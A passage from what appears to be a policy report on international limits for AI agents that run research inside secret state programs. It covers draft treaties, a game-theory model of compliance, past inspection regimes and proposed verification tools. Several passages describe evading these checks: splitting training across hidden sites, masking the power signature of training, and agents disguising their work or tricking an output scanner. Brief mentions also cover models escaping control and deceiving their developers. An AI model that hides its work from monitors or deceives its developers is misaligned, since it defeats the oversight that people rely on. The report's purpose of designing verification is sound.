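| UN weapons talks, 2027–2028 | Autonomous weapons | Undecided | Taking part | Taking part |

Xi's appeal in September for AI to stay under human control is broad enough to cover research, because a model that nobody supervised during training is not clearly under human control. Diplomats could build on the appeal, but as it stands, an agency's lawyers could easily explain why it does not forbid the reference run.

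### Proposals to limit research

Some Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on a more specific limit. In a statement after a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others proposed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit also covers creating new systems of equal or greater ability, as the agents in the reference case are doing. The statement does not specify how much approval is enough, so an agency might argue that its director's approval of the whole program on the first day was sufficient.

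Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley whose leaders think that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably kill everyone if companies or governments built it with current methods. The draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China. These are its main provisions:

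| Subject | Rule | Effect on the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training run above 10^24 operations, and no further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need a report in advance. | The run is 1,000 times over the limit and would pass it in about two hours. |
| Chips | Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared, monitored facility. | The agency would have to declare its data center. |
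| Research | No research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. | The agents' small experiments would be illegal too. |
| Enforcement | Members may take "protective actions" against a state that is building superintelligence. | Another member could sabotage or attack the data center. |

The chip rule makes the training rule harder to evade. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. A government that wanted to cheat would have to hide a larger cluster or find a much more efficient way to train.

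The ban on research is meant to stop people from finding more efficient methods, which a ban on large training runs alone would allow. It would cover better training algorithms, ways of spreading a run across many small sites, and more powerful AI chips. It is the hardest rule to enforce, because a few people can develop an algorithm without using many chips. State laboratories would be easier to bind than universities in one respect, because the United States government can tell its own employees what to work on, whereas a ban on private research would face a First Amendment challenge.

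The draft's limits apply to member states as well as to companies under their jurisdiction, so a defense ministry's training run would count like any other. The draft targets new capabilities, and armed forces could keep using existing models. It is better designed to cover secret programs than the EU AI Act, which excludes defense. But it would require much more of governments, because a defense ministry would have to let a foreign-led body monitor its chips.

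**Enforcement.** The agreement would let members take actions ranging from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes, including against countries outside it. Scher and colleagues want governments to treat superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival, which could make a strike proportionate. However, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either would hesitate to bomb the other's data center. A member might break the agreement, expecting that hesitation to protect it.

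The draft's training cap would restrict far more than automated research. It would stop all frontier training, however closely people supervised it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times as many operations as the draft allows. A narrower treaty could allow large training runs and ban only research in which AI agents choose the experiments. More governments might sign it, but inspectors would need to determine whether people or agents made each decision, while under the cap they would only need to count chips and operations. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

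A treaty would not remove the need for an American statute. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in American courts. In practice, presidents can also withdraw from treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A statute imposing the limit would remain in force until Congress repealed it. The statute would still have to cover agencies by name, because if Congress implemented the treaty using the July FRONTIER Act's definitions, the agency in the reference case would be free to continue.

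### The reciprocity objection

Senator McMahon called a promise not to build the hydrogen bomb a "mere paper pledge". The same objection applies to AI, and it depends on four premises:

1. Automated research would give a state a large military advantage.
2. Rivals would do the research in secret whatever this country did.
3. This country would not find out in time to catch up.
4. The advantage is worth more than the danger the research poses to the state that does it.

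If all four are true, a country that limits its own secret programs loses.

A much better model could plausibly provide a military advantage by finding weaknesses in an enemy's networks or speeding up weapons design. But a lead of a few weeks might disappear before the armed forces could turn the model into a working capability.

Rivals ignored American hesitation over the hydrogen bomb in 1949, when Soviet scientists had begun work on one before Truman decided. Secrecy makes rivals even more likely to ignore American restraint on AI. If the United States keeps its classified programs within a limit, Chinese leaders cannot see that it has done so and have no reason to do the same. A public statute would give them some evidence, but they would know that the NSA secretly wiretapped for years despite a statute restricting it.

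A country's ability to detect a violation in time depends on monitoring. A data center with 100,000 chips is hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images don't show whether people or AI agents are choosing the experiments.

People who object that a rival could cheat often assume, without saying so, that a country is worse off keeping a limit its rival breaks. That assumption was reasonable for the hydrogen bomb but may be false for a future AI model that could escape its developer's control. If that danger is large enough, a country would be better off keeping the limit even if it knew its rival was cheating.

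### What detection and danger change

A simple game shows how these premises interact. Suppose two countries have agreed to a research limit, and each must decide in secret whether to keep it. A country that breaks the limit alone gains an advantage worth 10, and the other loses 10. If both break it, the advantages cancel. Either way, a country that breaks the limit also has an expected loss of 4 from the danger of its own research. In the table, the first number in each cell is this country's result and the second is the rival's.

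| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **This country keeps the limit** | 0, 0 | −10, 6 |
| **This country breaks the limit** | 6, −10 | −4, −4 |

With these numbers, the objection is correct. This country does better by breaking the limit whether the rival keeps it (6 instead of 0) or breaks it (−4 instead of −10). The rival reasons the same way, so both break the limit and end up at −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

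Now suppose each country has a chance *p* of discovering the other's violation in time to cancel the advantage, and that the violator then suffers a penalty of 5, such as sanctions. A country that breaks the limit alone can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 4 − 5*p*, or 6 − 15*p*. This is negative once *p* exceeds 40 percent, so if each country trusts the other to comply, both will.

If the chance of detection, *p*, exceeds 60 percent, each country should keep the limit even if it expects its rival to break it. A country that keeps the limit while its rival breaks it can expect to lose 10(1 − *p*). If it also breaks the limit, it loses 4, assuming that neither violator punishes the other. Between 40 and 60 percent, each country should comply only if it expects the other to.

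More generally, with an advantage *A*, a danger *D* and a penalty *F*, the lower threshold is (*A* − *D*)/(*A* + *F*) and the higher one is 1 − *D*/*A*. The next table varies the danger, with the advantage fixed at 10 and the penalty at 5.

| Danger to the country that does the research | Chance of detection above which it pays to comply if the rival complies | Chance of detection above which it pays to comply even if the rival cheats |
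|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | 13% | 20% |
| 12 | None needed | None needed |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The more dangerous the research is to the country doing it, the less detection an agreement needs. Once the danger exceeds the advantage, neither detection nor an agreement is needed, because each country has its own reason to stop.

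Leaders act on their estimates of the danger, which may be far from accurate. An agency that wants to continue its program has a motive to play the danger down, and secrecy keeps other scientists from correcting it. Sharing evidence could therefore help an agreement as much as inspections. If American and Chinese engineers shared test results in which a model had deceived its developers, both governments might raise their estimates of the danger.

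An escaped model would probably harm other countries as well. This gives every country a stronger reason to want an agreement, but little more reason to limit its own research unilaterally, since a rival's escaped model would harm it either way.

The game also involves a single choice, while real programs continue for years. If each 90-day run had an independent 20 percent chance of discovery, a country that made four runs in a row would have a 59 percent chance of being caught. But a single successful run might be enough to give it a lasting advantage.

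### Acting alone, or by deterrence

A country can sometimes safely adopt a limit alone. The United States limited its own research on low-yield nuclear weapons from 1993 to 2003, and President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. For AI, the risk depends on how much human supervision slows the work. Suppose a country is six months ahead and supervision cuts its pace to four-fifths of its rival's. The rival would need 30 months to catch up, which is enough time to negotiate or change the law. But if the rival's unsupervised agents worked three times as fast as supervised teams, it would catch up in three months.

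Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen give some support to the more relaxed view. AsiaOne reported that he thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips. If he is right, the United States has some room to supervise its research properly. Bessent, however, argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

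Another possibility is a limit that Congress could lift if a rival broke a similar one. This is risky because the intelligence agencies would supply the evidence about the rival, and some of them might want to run the same research. Cleared committee leaders and their technical staff should see the raw evidence, and lifting the limit should require the same congressional resolution as any other exemption.

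*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could restrain one another without trust or treaties. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. According to the paper, a major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate it. It would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centers if those failed. Each state would expect this and hold back from building such AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the major powers.

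*Superintelligence Strategy* treats automated AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion", as especially worrying, so its argument applies directly to the reference case. In the game above, sabotage acts as a larger penalty. With the danger at 4, raising the penalty from 5 to 20 lowers the chance of detection needed between countries that expect each other to comply from 40 percent to 20 percent.

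Deterrence is least reliable against a secret program. A state cannot sabotage a training run it does not know about, and if the run lasts only 90 days, there is little time to discover it and respond. During the Cold War, by contrast, each side could see most of the other's missiles. An attack might also fail or start a war, and the target country could protect its program by burying its data center or splitting the work among several sites. Sabotage would do little to stop the use of a new algorithm that researchers had already copied elsewhere.

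If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how rivals would behave, though, the objection is much weaker. A country that let AI agents run its secret research would risk an attack on a data center that cost billions of dollars, so it would have a selfish reason to limit the program. But a rival that could not tell supervised research from unsupervised might attack either, so the limit would protect the data center only if the rival could check that the agency was obeying it.

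## Inspecting secret state facilities

From 1988 to 2009, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory and checked what came out of its gates. Few secret sites have been that open to inspection. Most weapons treaties exempt the most sensitive places, rely on what governments choose to declare, or provide no inspectors.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to build any and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. By May 2023 the agency had agreements for these checks with 182 states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*.

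The five weapon states do not have to accept inspections. All of them have volunteered some civilian sites, as the Arms Control Association explains, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. Britain may withdraw a facility or material for national security reasons, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page from ONR, its nuclear regulator. The American agreement excludes activities with direct national security significance. The five states made these offers to assure other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Under an AI treaty on the same model, inspectors would visit companies and open science projects such as Argonne's, but not the defense agency in the reference case.

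Inspections can also fail in a country that has accepted them, as they did in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared. Iraq was meanwhile building machines to enrich uranium for a bomb, and did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, a research center the inspectors visited. The annual inspections left this program "virtually undetected", according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). A specialist quoted by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said the flaw in the system was that Iraq's declarations "may have been correct, but they certainly were not complete". Hirsch (2004) wrote that the program was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying the enrichment machines away from a military base.

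The IAEA could fix part of this under its existing authority by using satellite images and swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. It needed new authority to look at the rest of a country's nuclear industry, from mines to waste. In 1997 its members adopted a model Additional Protocol, which each country could choose to accept, and 129 of these protocols were in force by 2017. A country with a protocol must declare much more, including government fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places to resolve questions, usually with 24 hours' notice.

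The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol requires states to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle, which is a useful precedent for AI. Inspectors also take swabs to detect undeclared nuclear work, but this method is not a useful precedent, because particles of enriched uranium can survive a thorough cleaning, while an agency can erase its training logs. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have accepted additional protocols too, but the American one, like the country's earlier safeguards agreement, lets the government exclude national security activities.

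### Germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and producing germ weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, and within about two years of signing it had set up Biopreparat. This organization was officially a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, but it secretly worked on turning plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons.

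Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons agency, employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the program's existence in 1992.

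The United States had its own secrets. On September 4, 2001, the New York Times revealed three American projects:

- The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs.
- Pentagon contractors had set up a small germ plant in Nevada using equipment on sale to anyone. They made harmless bacteria, to find out whether terrorists could do the same without attracting notice.
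- The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the existing vaccine.

Officials considered all three projects defensive, and the convention permits defensive research, though government lawyers had disagreed about the bomblet. That July the Bush administration had rejected a draft inspection system for the convention. Officials told the Times that the need to keep such projects secret was an important reason.

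These projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, and the officials may well have been right about the law. But a rival could not have known that, because research on defending against a weapon often involves making some of it. An agency could similarly say that it lets AI agents train a successor only to learn what a rival's agents could do. A research limit with an exception for defensive work would therefore need an outsider to judge each claim.

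### Challenge inspections

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the strongest inspection right. Any member may ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, and that country may not refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no country has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2018, a gas bomb killed about 43 people and injured more than 500 in the Syrian town of Douma. Even then, the treaty's organization used fact-finding missions instead. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes what a challenge inspection would have been as "uncharted territory". The Arms Control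 Association (2021) urged members to establish a precedent for using them.

Governments understandably hesitate to request an inspection. A government that does may have to reveal what its spies know, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and invites a request in return. The longer the right to request inspections goes unused, the more hostile its first use will seem. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by giving each side a quota of short-notice visits every year, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

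The deadlines for chemical inspections would also be too long. A host may keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. In that time, the machine in the reference case would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving a chemical plant while they wait, but such checks would not stop a data center's staff from deleting files.

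### Missiles

Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for much of the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Mikhail Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991 while each other's inspectors watched. At first, each side could also make up to 20 visits a year with as little as 16 hours' warning. The hardest site to verify was the factory at Votkinsk, where American inspectors lived. It had stopped making the banned SS-20 missile but still made the SS-25, which was legal and had a similar first stage. To tell the two apart, inspectors could measure the containers that left the factory and X-ray part of them. At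 missile bases, they used neutron detectors to distinguish the single warhead of an SS-25 from the three on an SS-20.

Satellites supported the inspectors. In their draft superintelligence agreement, Scher and colleagues borrowed these treaties' ban on interfering with another party's satellites and other remote monitoring.

The INF inspections worked because missiles are large, easy to count and slow to build, and because both sides opened comparable sites. The inspections ended as scheduled in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile starting in about 2008. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. New START, the last treaty with regular inspections of American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

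*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) doubts that the method used for missile inspections carries over to AI. Missile inspectors made physical measurements that any trained expert could check, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will do harm. This is a good objection to a treaty about how models behave, but it is weaker against a limit on computing, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

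### Confirming one fact and hiding the rest

A country will not let foreigners move freely around a secret site, so inspectors have developed ways to inspect one while learning very little about it. Under managed access, the host and the inspectors agree on what the inspectors must find out, and the host may hide everything else. At a chemical site, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and limit laboratory tests to checking whether a banned chemical is present. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. New START inspectors counted the covered warheads on a missile.

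The inspection rules for chemical weapons also let the host log off its computers. Under that rule, an inspector at a data center would learn little more than the number of machines. A treaty on AI research needs a way for inspectors to examine what is on the computers without taking anything away.

Nuclear scientists worked on a similar problem in the late 1990s. The United States, Russia and the IAEA wanted to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without learning the weapon's design. Their solution, called an information barrier, puts a radiation detector and a small computer inside a shielded box. The computer checks, for example, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and above an agreed mass, then shows the result with a green or red light while the detailed measurements stay inside the box.

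Both sides have to trust the box. The host fears that it hides a transmitter, and the inspectors fear that its light will turn green whatever it measures. One remedy is to build several identical boxes, let the inspectors pick one to take apart, and use another for the measurement. Engineers have demonstrated such systems, but no treaty has relied on one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for data centers. A small "trusted cluster" would receive a developer's code, data and models, run tests that both sides had read in advance, and release only the results. The inspectors would supply and run the cluster's computers, while the host would control the room and block every other way for information to get out.

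A single yes-or-no answer each week would reveal at most about a dozen bits in 90 days. The model in the reference case has 2 trillion parameters, so its weights would fill terabytes. Such a system could protect the weights very well if it worked as designed, but it would protect much less if inspectors could keep rewriting the questions.

### How many chips a secret run needs

The number of chips in a training run depends on the total operations, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the time available. A well-run project might get 40 percent of the H100's peak of about 10^15 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The reference run would therefore need

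10^27 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 320,000 chips.

At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

With newer chips, the run would need fewer chips and less power. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Argonne plans to use in Solstice, perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision most common in training. About 130,000 of them could do the run, using about 260 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each. Lower-precision arithmetic can roughly double their speed, so the 100,000 chips in the reference case would be enough.

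| Work | Time | H100 chips | Power | Blackwell chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run, 10^27 operations | 90 days | 320,000 | 450 MW | 130,000 | 260 MW |
| Large experiment, 10^25 operations | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |
| Small experiment, 10^21 operations | About 4 days | 8 | 11 kW | 3 | 6 kW |

The last row matters most for automated research. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable".

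An agency could also divide a large run among many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a run split among 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, and suggests that a state would willingly pay 30 percent more to evade a treaty this way. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The reference run would need 64 such sites. Building and staffing that many in secret would be hard, though armed forces have their own power sources, including naval reactors.

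Evasion also gets easier over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends held for three years, an agency could match the reference model with about 3.7 × 10^25 operations and only 4 megawatts. AI agents that speed up research could shorten that period considerably.

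### Finding hidden data centers

Satellites can find large data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size usually stands out because it has a row of tall cooling towers or big chillers next to a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

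The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one open study, whose classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment could work for 10,000 chips and cannot be ruled out for 100,000.

Electricity records also can't reliably identify a secret AI facility. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads. A site that uses less power than that looks like any of thousands of ordinary data centers.

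Tracking chips is a better way to look for hidden sites. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip's serial number and later check that the chip was still where its owner said. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for buildings, partly because most data centers contain few AI chips or none.

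A register started now would miss some existing chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing could leave only about a million unaccounted for, which is still three times as many as the reference run would need. A country that made its own chips could also leave some off the register unless inspectors had access to its factories.

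Chips could also help report their own location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometers away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this as possible soon, with the servers costing under $1 million over several years. An agency would object to connecting a classified data center to outside servers, so inspectors might have to count chips there in person.

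The agency in the reference case can find the building more easily than it can determine what the chips inside are doing, because satellite images cannot show that.

### Checking what known chips are doing

A power meter can help show whether a data center is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use has no such regular pattern when a data center only answers users' requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding this pattern with a meter on the cable that feeds the building. Inspectors do not have to trust the operator, and the meter needs to take only two readings a second.

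The method detected at least 96 percent of training that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With 288 five-minute readings a day, that rate would produce about three false alarms daily. The researchers also combined the readings over a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, to address this.

They then tried eight ways to hide the beat. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step wildly. At its strongest, this hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute readings, but at least 87 percent of runs were still caught within a day. In small tests, the operator also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to get an equally good model.

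All of the power data came from simulations, so the method still needs a test at a real data center. Other machines with a similar rhythm of power use could also trigger it. Detecting training would expose a violation of a ban on large runs, but it would not reveal whether a person or an AI agent chose the experiment. Under a treaty that allowed supervised training, legal work would set off the meter at the agency's data center every day.

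Checking who did the research requires records, and Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could tell whether those records are true. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the code and data for each stage. Inspectors pick a few stages at random and rerun them on the trusted cluster. If the results do not roughly match, the records are false. Inspectors then use power readings to check whether the chips did more work than the records show.

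This approach has unsolved problems. A developer might invent records that pass the test, and the inspectors need computers that neither side can corrupt. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) partly addresses the second problem with a method for recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world. Like all methods in this group, it does not cover undeclared chips.

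AI chips could keep the records themselves. Some already have security features that can certify which program they ran. But hardware companies have a poor history of defending such features. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. A state that had the chips in its own building and years to work on them would be a much stronger attacker than most.

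The check closest to the reference case is to read what the agents write. An agent that designs an experiment produces text and code, and another AI model could scan all of it for forbidden research. Scher thinks the scanner could report only the violations, which would protect other secrets. Companies already scan their models' output for misuse. But it is difficult to prove to a foreign inspector that the scanner checked everything. The agents might also disguise their work or trick the scanner, and an agency could run a few of them on undeclared chips.

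### People

Large secret projects need many people, any of whom might reveal the work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a separate way to catch a violation. Three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three rely on the chips, taps in the network between them, and sensors such as power meters.

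Methods that rely on people are the most ready to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview a site's staff. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a secret state program would also need protection, so Scher proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

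Biopreparat is a reason for caution because it employed tens of thousands of people and still stayed largely secret for about 15 years. One senior defector then revealed more than satellites had. A defector could also expose a secret AI program, but only if one of the few people who understand the AI agents' work is able and willing to reach the other side. Baker and colleagues mention the idea of training AIs that do engineering work to report violations, though an agency could train that behavior out of its own models.

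Interviews work best when inspectors already have something specific to ask about. For example, an engineer who has supposedly approved hundreds of experiments should be able to explain a few of them. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not shown that the devices screen people reliably.

### What is ready now

Ansari rated 20 technical methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion but pointed out that inspectors need less technology if they can enter a building and count the chips.

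| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has | Ready |
| Satellite images | Data centers above about 10 megawatts | Ready |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Anything an insider knows | Ready, but unpredictable |
| Register of new chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Possible within a few years |
| Timing signals to locate chips | Chips that have moved | Possible within a few years |
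| Power meter outside the building | Whether training is under way | Worked in simulation |
| Re-running recorded work | False training records | Needs development |
| Scanning agents' text and code | Agents designing experiments | In use at companies; needs development for treaties |
| Meters built into chips | Total operations | Needs five to eight years |

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for thousands of chips running for months. They think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on that scale confidently if engineers solve the remaining problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review of the field, reports serious doubts that AI verification can match nuclear verification, as well as the argument that concentrating on chips makes the task manageable. That argument is convincing for a cap on large runs but much less so for a ban on letting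 agents choose experiments, because breaking the ban may take only a few chips for a few days.

Even six excellent layers of verification at a declared data center would not detect research done elsewhere. A cheater will choose the weakest point, which for now is a hidden cluster.

### An inspection of the reference case

Inspectors from the agency's own country, if they had clearances, would not need an information barrier. A foreign inspection would have to be narrower. It might go like this:

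1. Each country declares every site with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Inspectors arrive with a day's notice, choose racks at random and check the serial numbers. The host may cover screens and close unrelated rooms.
2. The inspectors attach sealed power meters to the supply cables, after taking apart a few identical ones with the host.
3. A trusted cluster inside the building receives the full training records, re-runs a random sample and compares the total with the power readings.
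4. The same cluster checks whether a named person chose each sampled experiment and had a realistic amount of time to review it. Inspectors see only "pass" or "fail".
5. After a failure, they may interview the people named in the records within 24 hours, with an official from the host country present.

Countries could begin the first step immediately, but the third and fourth depend on technology that does not yet exist in a form rivals would trust. The interviews matter because an agency could have agents write the reasons for an experiment and an engineer sign them.

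The data center's location would greatly affect how easily a government could accept inspections. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers inside sensitive military sites, because a government that might accept inspectors in an ordinary building would refuse them at a weapons laboratory. The high-security computing centers that NSPM-11 calls for could be built apart from other secret work, with their own gate and power supply. That would be somewhat less convenient and would make them easier for an enemy to target. If the agency instead built its data center at a place like Groom Lake, even willing leaders would find it hard to let a Chinese inspector in.

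Inspectors still could not find small hidden experiments, but they might find the results. Scher argues that methods found on a few chips often have to be tested at a larger scale, and some of the most important ones work differently there. An agency that wanted a frontier model would eventually have to use its discoveries in a large, declared data center. Inspectors there could review the training code with software that reports only methods they had not seen before.

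A new method would not by itself prove a violation, because people make discoveries too. But the inspectors could ask for records of the experiments that led to it. If the agency could not produce them, or if they showed far fewer experiments than the discovery would normally take, the inspectors would have a specific reason to look for an undeclared cluster.
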